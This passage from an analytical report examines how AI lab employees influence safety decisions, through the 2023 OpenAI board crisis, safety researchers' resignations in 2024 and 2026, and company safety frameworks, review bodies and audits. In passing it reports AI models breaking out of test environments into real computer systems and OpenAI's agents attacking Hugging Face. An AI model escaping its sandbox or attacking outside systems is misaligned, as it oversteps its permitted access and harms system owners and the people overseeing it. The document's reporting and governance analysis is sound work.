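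Brockman's words "at this time" also left him free to give again. He had not made the second donation by the start of October. Later that month, the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑* reported a $25 million gift from the couple to Leading the Future. The amount matches their 2025 donation, so the article may refer to that one.

The dispute doesn't seem to have weakened him at OpenAI either. By August he was becoming more involved at every level of the company as it prepared for an expected share listing, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

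Leading the Future managed without the missing $25 million, which would have added about a third to what its main super PAC had raised by June. The network still reported $34 million in hand in late October. It had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by then, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of election filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November.

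OpenAI also kept up its political work on data centres, this time in its own name. Yildirim notes that in September it was among the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to work with local politicians to prevent bans on building data centres.

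## Resignations and threats to leave

During the super PAC dispute, OpenAI staff warned that researchers might defect to Anthropic, but no group of them publicly threatened to leave. In November 2023, almost the whole company had made such a threat, and the board gave in within two days.

When employees threaten to leave, managers can still concede or buy them off. Once an employee resigns, the company has already lost them and gains little by meeting their demand. But people who have left can speak more freely, unless they signed an agreement to keep quiet, and the public may take them more seriously if they gave up money to go. A resignation can also make managers more likely to believe the next threat from colleagues who stay. But it can come too late to change the decision at issue. Alex Turner left Google after it had signed its Pentagon contract, when his departure could no longer affect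 the terms.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board's job was to hold OpenAI to its mission, even if investors lost money. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned that day. Three senior researchers also resigned that night, including Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

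Investors and OpenAI executives spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. The board refused, and on Sunday night it hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and already had rights to much of its technology.

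On Monday the staff sent the board a letter, which quickly became public. The signers wrote that they might resign and join the new group at Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. They would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and the board appointed two new independent members and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and the number soon passed 700, more than nine in ten. Sutskever also signed, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

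Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce whom the staff had suggested, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The staff won their main demand but not all of the others. Altman and Brockman did not initially rejoin the board, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. In March 2024 the law firm that ran it concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

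The staff were only partly responsible for the outcome. Investors had been pressing the board since Friday, but it was still turning them down on Sunday. The main changes between then and Tuesday were Microsoft's offer and the staff letter, which strengthened each other. The offer gave the 700 people threatening to quit somewhere to work, and their letter meant Microsoft could gain many more people than the two executives and perhaps a few loyal researchers it would otherwise have hired.

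The offer also meant that the directors could not stop the research by refusing, because the staff planned to continue it at Microsoft, where the directors would have had no authority over it. The directors had no large shareholdings to protect, and the signers accused them of telling executives that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission". Without the offer, a board that believed this might have let everyone leave.

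In this case a staff coalition defeated the board, whose job was to restrain management. Even Jan Leike of the Superalignment team, who quit over safety six months later, publicly called on the board to resign.

The coalition at OpenAI had advantages that few other staff coalitions will have. Its most senior backer was the dismissed chief executive, and most of the other executives also supported it, so employees had little reason to fear punishment for joining. Its opponents were a handful of directors, most of whom had no say over anyone's daily work. The episode shows how much power the staff had when they agreed with their managers, but it is weak evidence of what they could have won if their managers had opposed them.

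### Why nearly everyone signed

Tammy Madsen attributed the staff's threat to leave to their commitment to one another and to the mission. Her explanation was easier to believe because the directors said so little about why they had dismissed Sam Altman. According to OpenAI's summary of the later investigation, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. So the board had given even its most safety-minded employees no safety reason to support it.

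Others think money mattered more. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Some long-serving employees stood to make millions of dollars from the sale, which Altman's dismissal put in doubt. The sale went ahead a few months after he returned.

Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that employees supported Altman's return because they had seen him retaliate against people and were afraid to oppose him, and because many believed the company would fall apart without him. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some staff had felt pressure to sign. Participation thresholds help explain the last few hundred signatures, since refusing to sign a letter takes more courage than signing it once 600 colleagues have done so.

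Each of these motives gave employees a reason to sign that weekend, so the number of signatures can't show which was strongest. Comparing employees who had many shares to sell with recent recruits who had none would help, but there is no public data for that comparison.

Business Insider also found that hardly anyone wanted to work for Microsoft. Many of the 700 might therefore have stayed if the board had held out. But the directors could not know how many, and losing even half the staff could have ruined the company.

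### Leaving to found a competitor

Three years earlier, a smaller group had left OpenAI without a public ultimatum. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left in December 2020 with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei later denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said that continuing to argue with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to go with people you trust and try your own. OpenAI wished the group well and wrote that their new project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

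OpenAI announced no change of policy in response, but the people who left gained a company whose rules they could write themselves. Although their departure left OpenAI with fewer internal critics, they avoided part of the loss that Hirschman worried about by staying together.

Their departure also strengthened the position of the researchers who stayed, who could now move to a competitor that did similar work and put more emphasis on safety. The founders hoped to influence OpenAI from outside as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the plan as a "race to the top", in which AI companies would compete on safety. There is some sign that this happened, since Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI published one three months later, though the order alone doesn't prove that OpenAI was copying. But Anthropic also became one more company trying to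 build the most capable model, and some of its own staff eventually resigned over that.

### The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. On 14 May Sutskever announced that he was leaving too, without criticising the company, and Leike resigned within hours.

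Leike was blunter. He criticised OpenAI's priorities and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported after the resignations that the team never received it. Altman agreed with Leike and said OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Brockman then published a longer defence of the company's record.

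By then OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Kokotajlo told Fortune that August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future systems were left. Leike joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, who had taken over his alignment work at OpenAI. In October Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for future systems, left to do research more independently. OpenAI broke up his team too.

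Two changes followed the May resignations. OpenAI dropped the exit terms that had silenced former staff, but only after journalists published the documents. Kokotajlo had helped to expose the terms by refusing to sign, so the link between his departure and this change is fairly clear. On 28 May OpenAI's board also set up a safety and security committee, which included Altman. Nobody has shown that the resignations prompted this. The timing suggests a response to the criticism, but OpenAI announced the committee along with the news that it had begun training its next model.

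Neither change gave Leike's researchers the computing power they had asked for. Leike had led the team for ten months and still couldn't get the company to keep its promise, which suggests that he had little influence left to lose by resigning. People who favour staying can still point out that the team ended when its leaders left.

### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Five days later the posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), an entry on a personal technology blog.

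Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He argued that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure of competition, though he did not accuse either of faking it, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

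A former Anthropic employee told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Leaving then cost him a lot, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Giving up the shares also makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company with frightening claims about its product, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead but was worried about what it would do later, so he had no specific breach for the company to correct.

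Anthropic staff mostly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, responded that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

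Within days of the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. This was a large change in his public position as head of Anthropic. Amodei writes that he had become convinced "over the last few months", partly because progress had been so fast since the summer, so the resignation may not have prompted the change.

There had also been earlier pressure. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Over the summer, models at both Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and into real computer systems, and both companies had paused some of their work while they investigated. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published or how strongly he wrote, but Coxon can't have caused the pauses.

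Coxon had a clearer effect on politicians. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes dozens of them, in the United States and elsewhere, calling for new safety rules after the news broke. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Leike's similar warning in 2024 had reached far fewer people. It helped Coxon that he spoke a few weeks after the break-ins and that colleagues backed him under their own names while still employed.

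David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public at the start of October. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, and after three and a half years he was among its longest-serving employees. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument. OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson thought this guarantees occasional failures, and that they grow as the systems become more capable. He pointed to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

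Robinson wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, where learning through accidents is too dangerous. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). This doesn't really answer him, because he was criticising the practice of making improvements after each problem. OpenAI had paused some training shortly before his essay appeared, so the essay did not cause that pause. His case shows why a resignation's influence on policy is hard to trace. A company can respond to criticism by adding a test or a sign-off, but Robinson's complaint was about how people at OpenAI work, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that had changed.

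### The argument over staying or leaving

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on 8 October 2026, asking safety-minded staff to quit (Bengio, 2026). He addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and admitted that he had once played down the dangers himself so that he could keep doing work he loved. He granted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model.

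Bengio was recruiting them as well as giving them moral advice. He runs LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His interest in hiring them doesn't make the advice wrong, but a researcher with an offer from LawZero faces an easier choice than one who would be leaving without another job.

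People who favour staying worry about who would replace those who leave. Take a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom put safety first. If 50 of these resign and one in ten of their replacements shares that priority, the company still has 1,000 researchers and works about as fast as before, but only 55 of them put safety first. Colleagues then hear fewer objections in meetings, and the next internal petition has fewer likely signers.

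The essayist Scott Alexander published the best-known case for staying, *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), on 31 October. He coined the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the opposing view. He wants a global pause in AI development, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that governments will agree to one. Plan C is his fallback if nobody can stop the race. The companies that take safety most seriously would build up a lead, then stop and use the time for safety research with the most advanced models available. They would release their own models only just before a less careful competitor caught up. The plan needs cautious companies in the lead with strong safety teams, so it becomes harder to carry out each time a worried researcher resigns.

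This argument depends on the company stopping when the time comes. Alexander lists ensuring this as one of Plan C's requirements, and staff who stay could presumably help enforce it. But they would have to persuade management when the company had the most to lose by stopping.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that the world needs a fallback and calls this Alexander's strongest point. If every cautious employee left at once, the fallback would suffer. But unlike Alexander, he thinks a moderate number quitting and sounding the alarm would more likely help than harm, even if the race continues, although he isn't sure. He also thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

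Vitalik Buterin (2026), a cryptocurrency pioneer and admirer of Alexander, made the most basic objection to Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argued that Plan C was in practice the same as the openly nationalist plan to win the AI race, since under both, people who consider themselves the good side would build dangerous AI as fast as possible. Alexander replied that he wanted a pause that included governments or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

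A more practical objection is that safety teams may not achieve much by staying. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most safety work at these companies enables or excuses building larger models and leaves the hard problems unsolved. If so, the 50 people who resigned in the example above gave up little useful influence. Hubinger is a partial counterexample, because he stayed and his public agreement probably did more for Coxon's credibility than another resignation would have. But a company can tolerate such frankness indefinitely if it doesn't have to change anything in response.

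The two sides also tend to discuss employees as if their jobs were alike. Coxon trained more capable models, work that both sides would like to slow down, so Anthropic lost some capacity to race when he left. When Leike left, OpenAI lost a leader of the research that both sides want more of. The case for staying is much stronger for someone like Leike, unless the company's leaders have already stopped listening.

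Joe Benton took a middle course when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that politicians won't act while only the companies can see what their newest models do, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. At METR he can still use his expertise, and he no longer depends on an AI company's managers to act on it. But he can no longer see Anthropic from the inside, and METR will need access from companies like Anthropic to do its work.

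### Evidence that could decide it

Some of this dispute is moral, and data won't settle whether it is wrong to help build something dangerous in order to make it less dangerous. But much of it is about facts that someone could check.

One open question is who replaces the people who leave. A company could survey its researchers on AI risk every year and compare the answers before and after a wave of departures. If the share who put safety first recovered within a year, the strongest argument for staying would be much weaker. Another open question is how often safety staff change a decision. Companies know which launches they delayed, which tests they added and which warnings they overrode, but they seldom publish this information. Former employees could supply some of it. Robinson, who worked on 12 launches, is better placed than most to say how many his team changed.

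It would be harder to measure what people achieve by leaving, because resignations tend to come when something has already gone wrong, and any new rule that follows might have come anyway. A fairer test would compare similar incidents that did and did not lead to a public resignation, but there have been too few of either to say much. Coxon's case may become more informative once it is clear whether any of the laws politicians promised that week have passed.

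Whether safety researchers should quit could also depend on how many would leave. One researcher in a team of a hundred may do more good by quitting publicly than by staying, but the departure of fifty could wreck the team. They therefore have a reason to decide together. If they do, they could tell their company, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, which specific act would make them all resign, and keep working unless it happened.

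## Safety teams, review bodies and written commitments

Staff have to organise a threat to resign all over again for the next dispute, and Google employees made the same complaint about petitions in 2018. A coalition that wants a lasting change may therefore ask for something that will go on raising its concern after the campaign ends, such as a team with a budget, a review before release, a written framework or an internal audit. Arrangements differ between companies, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

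| | Who can start it | Who can overrule it | What it may see | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | An executive who controls a budget | That executive, or whoever allocates staff and computing power | Models and data that managers let it use | The head of research or the chief executive |
| Release or contract review | Management, which decides what triggers it | The chief executive | Test results and plans that other teams prepare | The executive who makes the final decision |
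| Written framework | Management, often with the board's approval | Anyone with the power to amend it | Whatever the required reports contain | The board, and the public if the company publishes results |
| Internal audit | The board, by approving an audit plan | The board | In principle, any internal record | The board |

Ordinary employees can't create a safety team, review body or written commitment themselves. They can draft the proposal, find a senior sponsor for it and, once a team or body exists, work for it or bring it their concerns.

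### A team with a promised budget

A written budget can fail to secure resources for a safety team, as when OpenAI did not keep its promise of computing power to its Superalignment team. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of only the computing power it had secured "to date", for use over the next four years. Fortune reported that OpenAI often turned down the team leaders' requests for more chips.

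The wording made a breach hard to prove. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips when it makes such a promise. The safety team might expect to use 20,000 of them throughout the four years, but managers might read the promise as a total and supply very little until the fourth year. By then the company might own 500,000 chips, so even 20,000 would be only 4 per cent.

Nobody independent could enforce the promise either, so the researchers had to appeal to the same executives who were dividing the chips between them and everyone else. A fixed quarterly allocation, with a right to take any shortfall to the board, would have given them something to enforce. OpenAI broke up the team after ten months, which left nobody to claim the rest of the promised chips.

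### A review before a contract

In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, but Google officially cited a lack of resources. Both explanations could be true, since a company short of engineers may well drop the project its reviewers like least.

If the review did cause the withdrawal, it achieved something that the petitions of those years had not. Google had dropped its ban on weapons a year earlier, so no published prohibition obliged it to leave. But it gave up fairly little by leaving, because it lost only a chance of winning, as it had with the JEDI cloud contract in 2018. Two months later it signed the classified contract that hundreds of its employees had opposed.

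The official explanation, a shortage of resources, also limited how staff could use the result. If Google had announced that it was refusing for ethical reasons to help build drone swarms, employees could have quoted this in the argument over the April contract. A decision based on resources sets no precedent, and the company can reverse it when it has more engineers.

### What the written frameworks give staff

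Most frontier companies now have a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists their shared features, including plans for halting development, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the framework. How useful a framework is to employees depends on its details.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the main role to a Safety Advisory Group. Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and send the group a report. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has crossed one, the group reads a second report, on safeguards, and recommends release, more checks or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides.

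The group has little independence. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also make decisions without it, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the leaders' decision, and the board can reverse it.

Under the framework, any employee can report a suspected breach or raise concerns about how OpenAI is applying the rules, and OpenAI commits to investigate. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. The right to a summary may be more useful to a coalition than the right to report, because staff can compare the recommendation with what the company then did.

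In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems, preparedness, information security and compliance, the general counsel, and executive leadership. An engineer who wants a change therefore needs a sponsor from that list, and most of the people on it are executives. The legal department runs the process, and OpenAI must show important changes to a board committee and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days.

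Anthropic has moved further from its original commitments. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company's first policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that approach on 24 February 2026, the same day the Pentagon gave it three days to drop its limits on military use. It loosened its own safety policy but kept the military limits, which were in a contract.

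Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. It also publishes safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and Risk Reports that explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its dangers.

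This changes what an employee can argue. Under the first policy, an employee who showed that the safeguards were inadequate could also say that the company had promised to stop. Now the employee has to show that the reasoning in a Risk Report is wrong or that the company has missed a goal. The reports still give staff more information to use in their arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is well over 70 pages long and covers the review done before the company's own staff start using a new model.

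OpenAI also has an escape clause, which lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that reducing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its protection stronger than the other developer's.

Staff at Anthropic report suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. In the 2025 version, Anthropic promised a way to report anonymously, and it now publishes a separate policy on such reports and on retaliation. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to ask for an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes.

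| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the risk | Safety Advisory Group, which management appoints | Staff who write the Risk Reports, and in some cases outside reviewers |
| Who can step in above management | The board, which can reverse a decision, and its safety committee, which can review one | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review |
| What staff may see | A summary of test results and advice, on request | Published Risk Reports, with some redactions |
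| How staff report a breach | Through the company's policy on raising concerns | To the Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymously if they wish |
| Who may change the text | Management, after the advisory group's review | In the 2025 version, the board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

Google DeepMind gives the comparable role to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve the plan for dealing with a model that reaches a warning threshold. These councils are part of the company, so here too management is checking itself.

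All three companies can rewrite these documents, and Anthropic does so often. It issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. It publishes a marked-up copy with each new version, so employees can at least see what it has removed. Frequent revision gives a coalition more chances to add a sentence to the policy and management more chances to remove it.

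### A framework that slowed a model

The best evidence that a framework can bind a company comes from OpenAI's model Astra. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests showed a large advance in the model's hacking ability, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" capability, the top level in its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

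The framework requires safeguards for models at this level during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements and said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With suitable tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework delayed Astra but did not block it, and the model was publicly available by November.

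OpenAI wrote the rule before it knew which model would trigger it, and applied it while the result was still in doubt. Both points count in favour of written commitments. But OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and executives worried about another incident may have welcomed a delay anyway. No public evidence shows that a staff campaign caused the delay, although employees ran the tests that led to it.

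Astra also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's framework. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in August OpenAI called the original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Employees have little time to comment when a company rewrites its rules during an emergency, even if the changes may well improve them.

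### OpenAI's new reviews

On 28 September, during a pause in training its most capable models, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. It called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the framework that would turn these practices into rules.

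By 18 November OpenAI had introduced one review for when a model moves from research to use by the company's staff, and another for when it moves from staff use to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections for each stage. Research models run in closed environments without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

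Staged reviews could help employees by letting them object before the company commits to a launch date. The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed often had no such chance. A safety case also requires someone to write down the argument that a system is safe, so a colleague can point to the step that fails. This only works if colleagues outside the project can read the document.

OpenAI is also letting outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements cover discussions with employees, disputes over the work, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. An employee who can talk to an assessor can raise a concern without going through a manager, resigning or calling a journalist. The first results will show more about how freely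 people can speak.

The summer's incidents explain these rules better than any staff demand does. Still, the change partly addresses David Robinson's criticism that OpenAI learned about safety through accidents, because the company now wants the argument for safety before training continues.

### Deadlines from the White House

The US government has also asked for safety teams and audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

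The dates implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, so a company that misses a date does not break the law.

The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor's contract might reflect what the company wants examined. But even a weak arrangement could help staff, because a company that has told the White House it has a safety team would find it more embarrassing to dissolve the team, as OpenAI did in 2024, or to leave it without resources.

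### An auditor who reports to the board

Banks and listed companies commonly have internal auditors, who work there all year, unlike outside auditors, and who check whether the company's controls work and report to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) proposed the same for AI developers in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They found little evidence that anyone was checking these companies as whole organisations, and outside evaluators mostly tested particular models or safeguards.

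The proposal turns on four design choices, and each one deals with a weakness in simpler arrangements.

| Design choice | Weakness it addresses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Examine models, the systems around them and the people who decide | Good paperwork can hide failing controls, and good test results can hide a bad decision | More specialists and more money |
| Keep a chief auditor inside and bring in outside experts | Employees seem to be marking their own work, while outsiders don't know how the company operates | Disputes over who owns the findings |
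| Audit fast-changing areas more often, with quick reviews after incidents | Findings go out of date | Time taken from engineering and safety work |
| Give auditors controlled access to staff, records and technical systems | An auditor who sees only written policies can't tell whether anyone follows them | A greater risk of leaks or theft |

On the first choice, Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax as a warning. It had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but in 2017 attackers got in through a known flaw it had not fixed. An audit of its decision-making alone might have found nothing wrong. Testing only the AI model, on the other hand, can't reveal whether an executive ignored the results or whether a thief could copy the model.

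One proposal is to employ a chief auditor who can call in specialists. When METR, an outside group, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI systems, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself. This protected Anthropic's secrets but limited what METR could verify.

Timing is the hardest of the four. High-risk areas in other industries typically get yearly audits, but frontier companies were releasing major models about every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. Quarterly audits would be more current, but they would take up much of the time of the people they are meant to help. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for governance, which changes slowly, and quick reviews when something unexpected happens. A quick review takes six to eight weeks, which is up to half the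 usual gap between releases.

Employees could not order an audit under this design, because the chief auditor would propose the audit plan and the board would approve it. But staff could tell the auditor about a release that lacked the required safety approval, which Gomez and colleagues list as one possible reason for an unscheduled review. An auditor could also have dealt with the Superalignment dispute quite easily by comparing the chips OpenAI had promised with the chips it supplied and reporting the difference to the board.

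### Whether these bodies absorb dissent

A company can also use a safety team or review body to keep its critics busy. The company gives them a job, a procedure and a duty of confidentiality, and then makes the decisions it would have made anyway. Other employees may see that a committee is handling the problem and decide they don't need to sign a petition, so the coalition loses the pressure that led the company to create the committee.

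OpenAI recruited researchers with a promise of computing power and did not deliver it. At Google DeepMind, Alex Turner proposed a review body through the proper channel, but policy staff had not evaluated it by the time the company signed its Pentagon contract. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause when keeping it began to look like a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company find "a good balance". He could be right, since faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but a team under pressure to launch would probably say the same.

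Astra is the strongest case on the other side, and the drone contest may be another. Review bodies also give staff early knowledge of decisions, which petitions don't. Many Google employees learned of the classified contract only after the company had signed it, while a member of a review body would expect to see such a contract in draft. Someone who knows the decision is coming can alert a sponsor or ask for a condition while it is still easy to add.

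But Astra doesn't show that the advisory group can stop something executives want, because OpenAI's leaders announced the slowdown themselves. A better test would be a release that the group opposed and the chief executive favoured. OpenAI keeps records of the group's advice and lets employees request summaries, so staff could work out how often this has happened and who won. The outside assessors could publish the count if their agreements with OpenAI allow it.

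## Boards, trusts and shareholders: who can overrule management

OpenAI's executives can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, but the board can reverse their decision. Most companies give their boards this kind of power. In the usual arrangement, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it, shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the executives hire everyone else. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have good reason to put shareholders' financial interests first.

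OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which have shareholders but require their directors to also consider a stated public purpose. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no such foundation or trust, but its two founders hold just over half of the shareholder votes.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet |
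|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The OpenAI Foundation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority, and shareholders choose the rest | Shareholders, among whom the founders can outvote everyone else |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The company's board | The company's board |
| What formal say employees have | No reserved seat | No reserved seat, but a planned class of employee shares with votes on a few matters | No reserved seat, and most shares that staff receive carry no vote |

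### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

Until 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company, so four directors could dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

In April 2025, twelve former employees who objected to the plan asked a federal court to accept their amicus brief in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that its leaders had stressed this control when recruiting and reassuring staff. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that another former employee, Page Hedley, helped organise letters urging the attorneys general of California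 and Delaware to block the plan.

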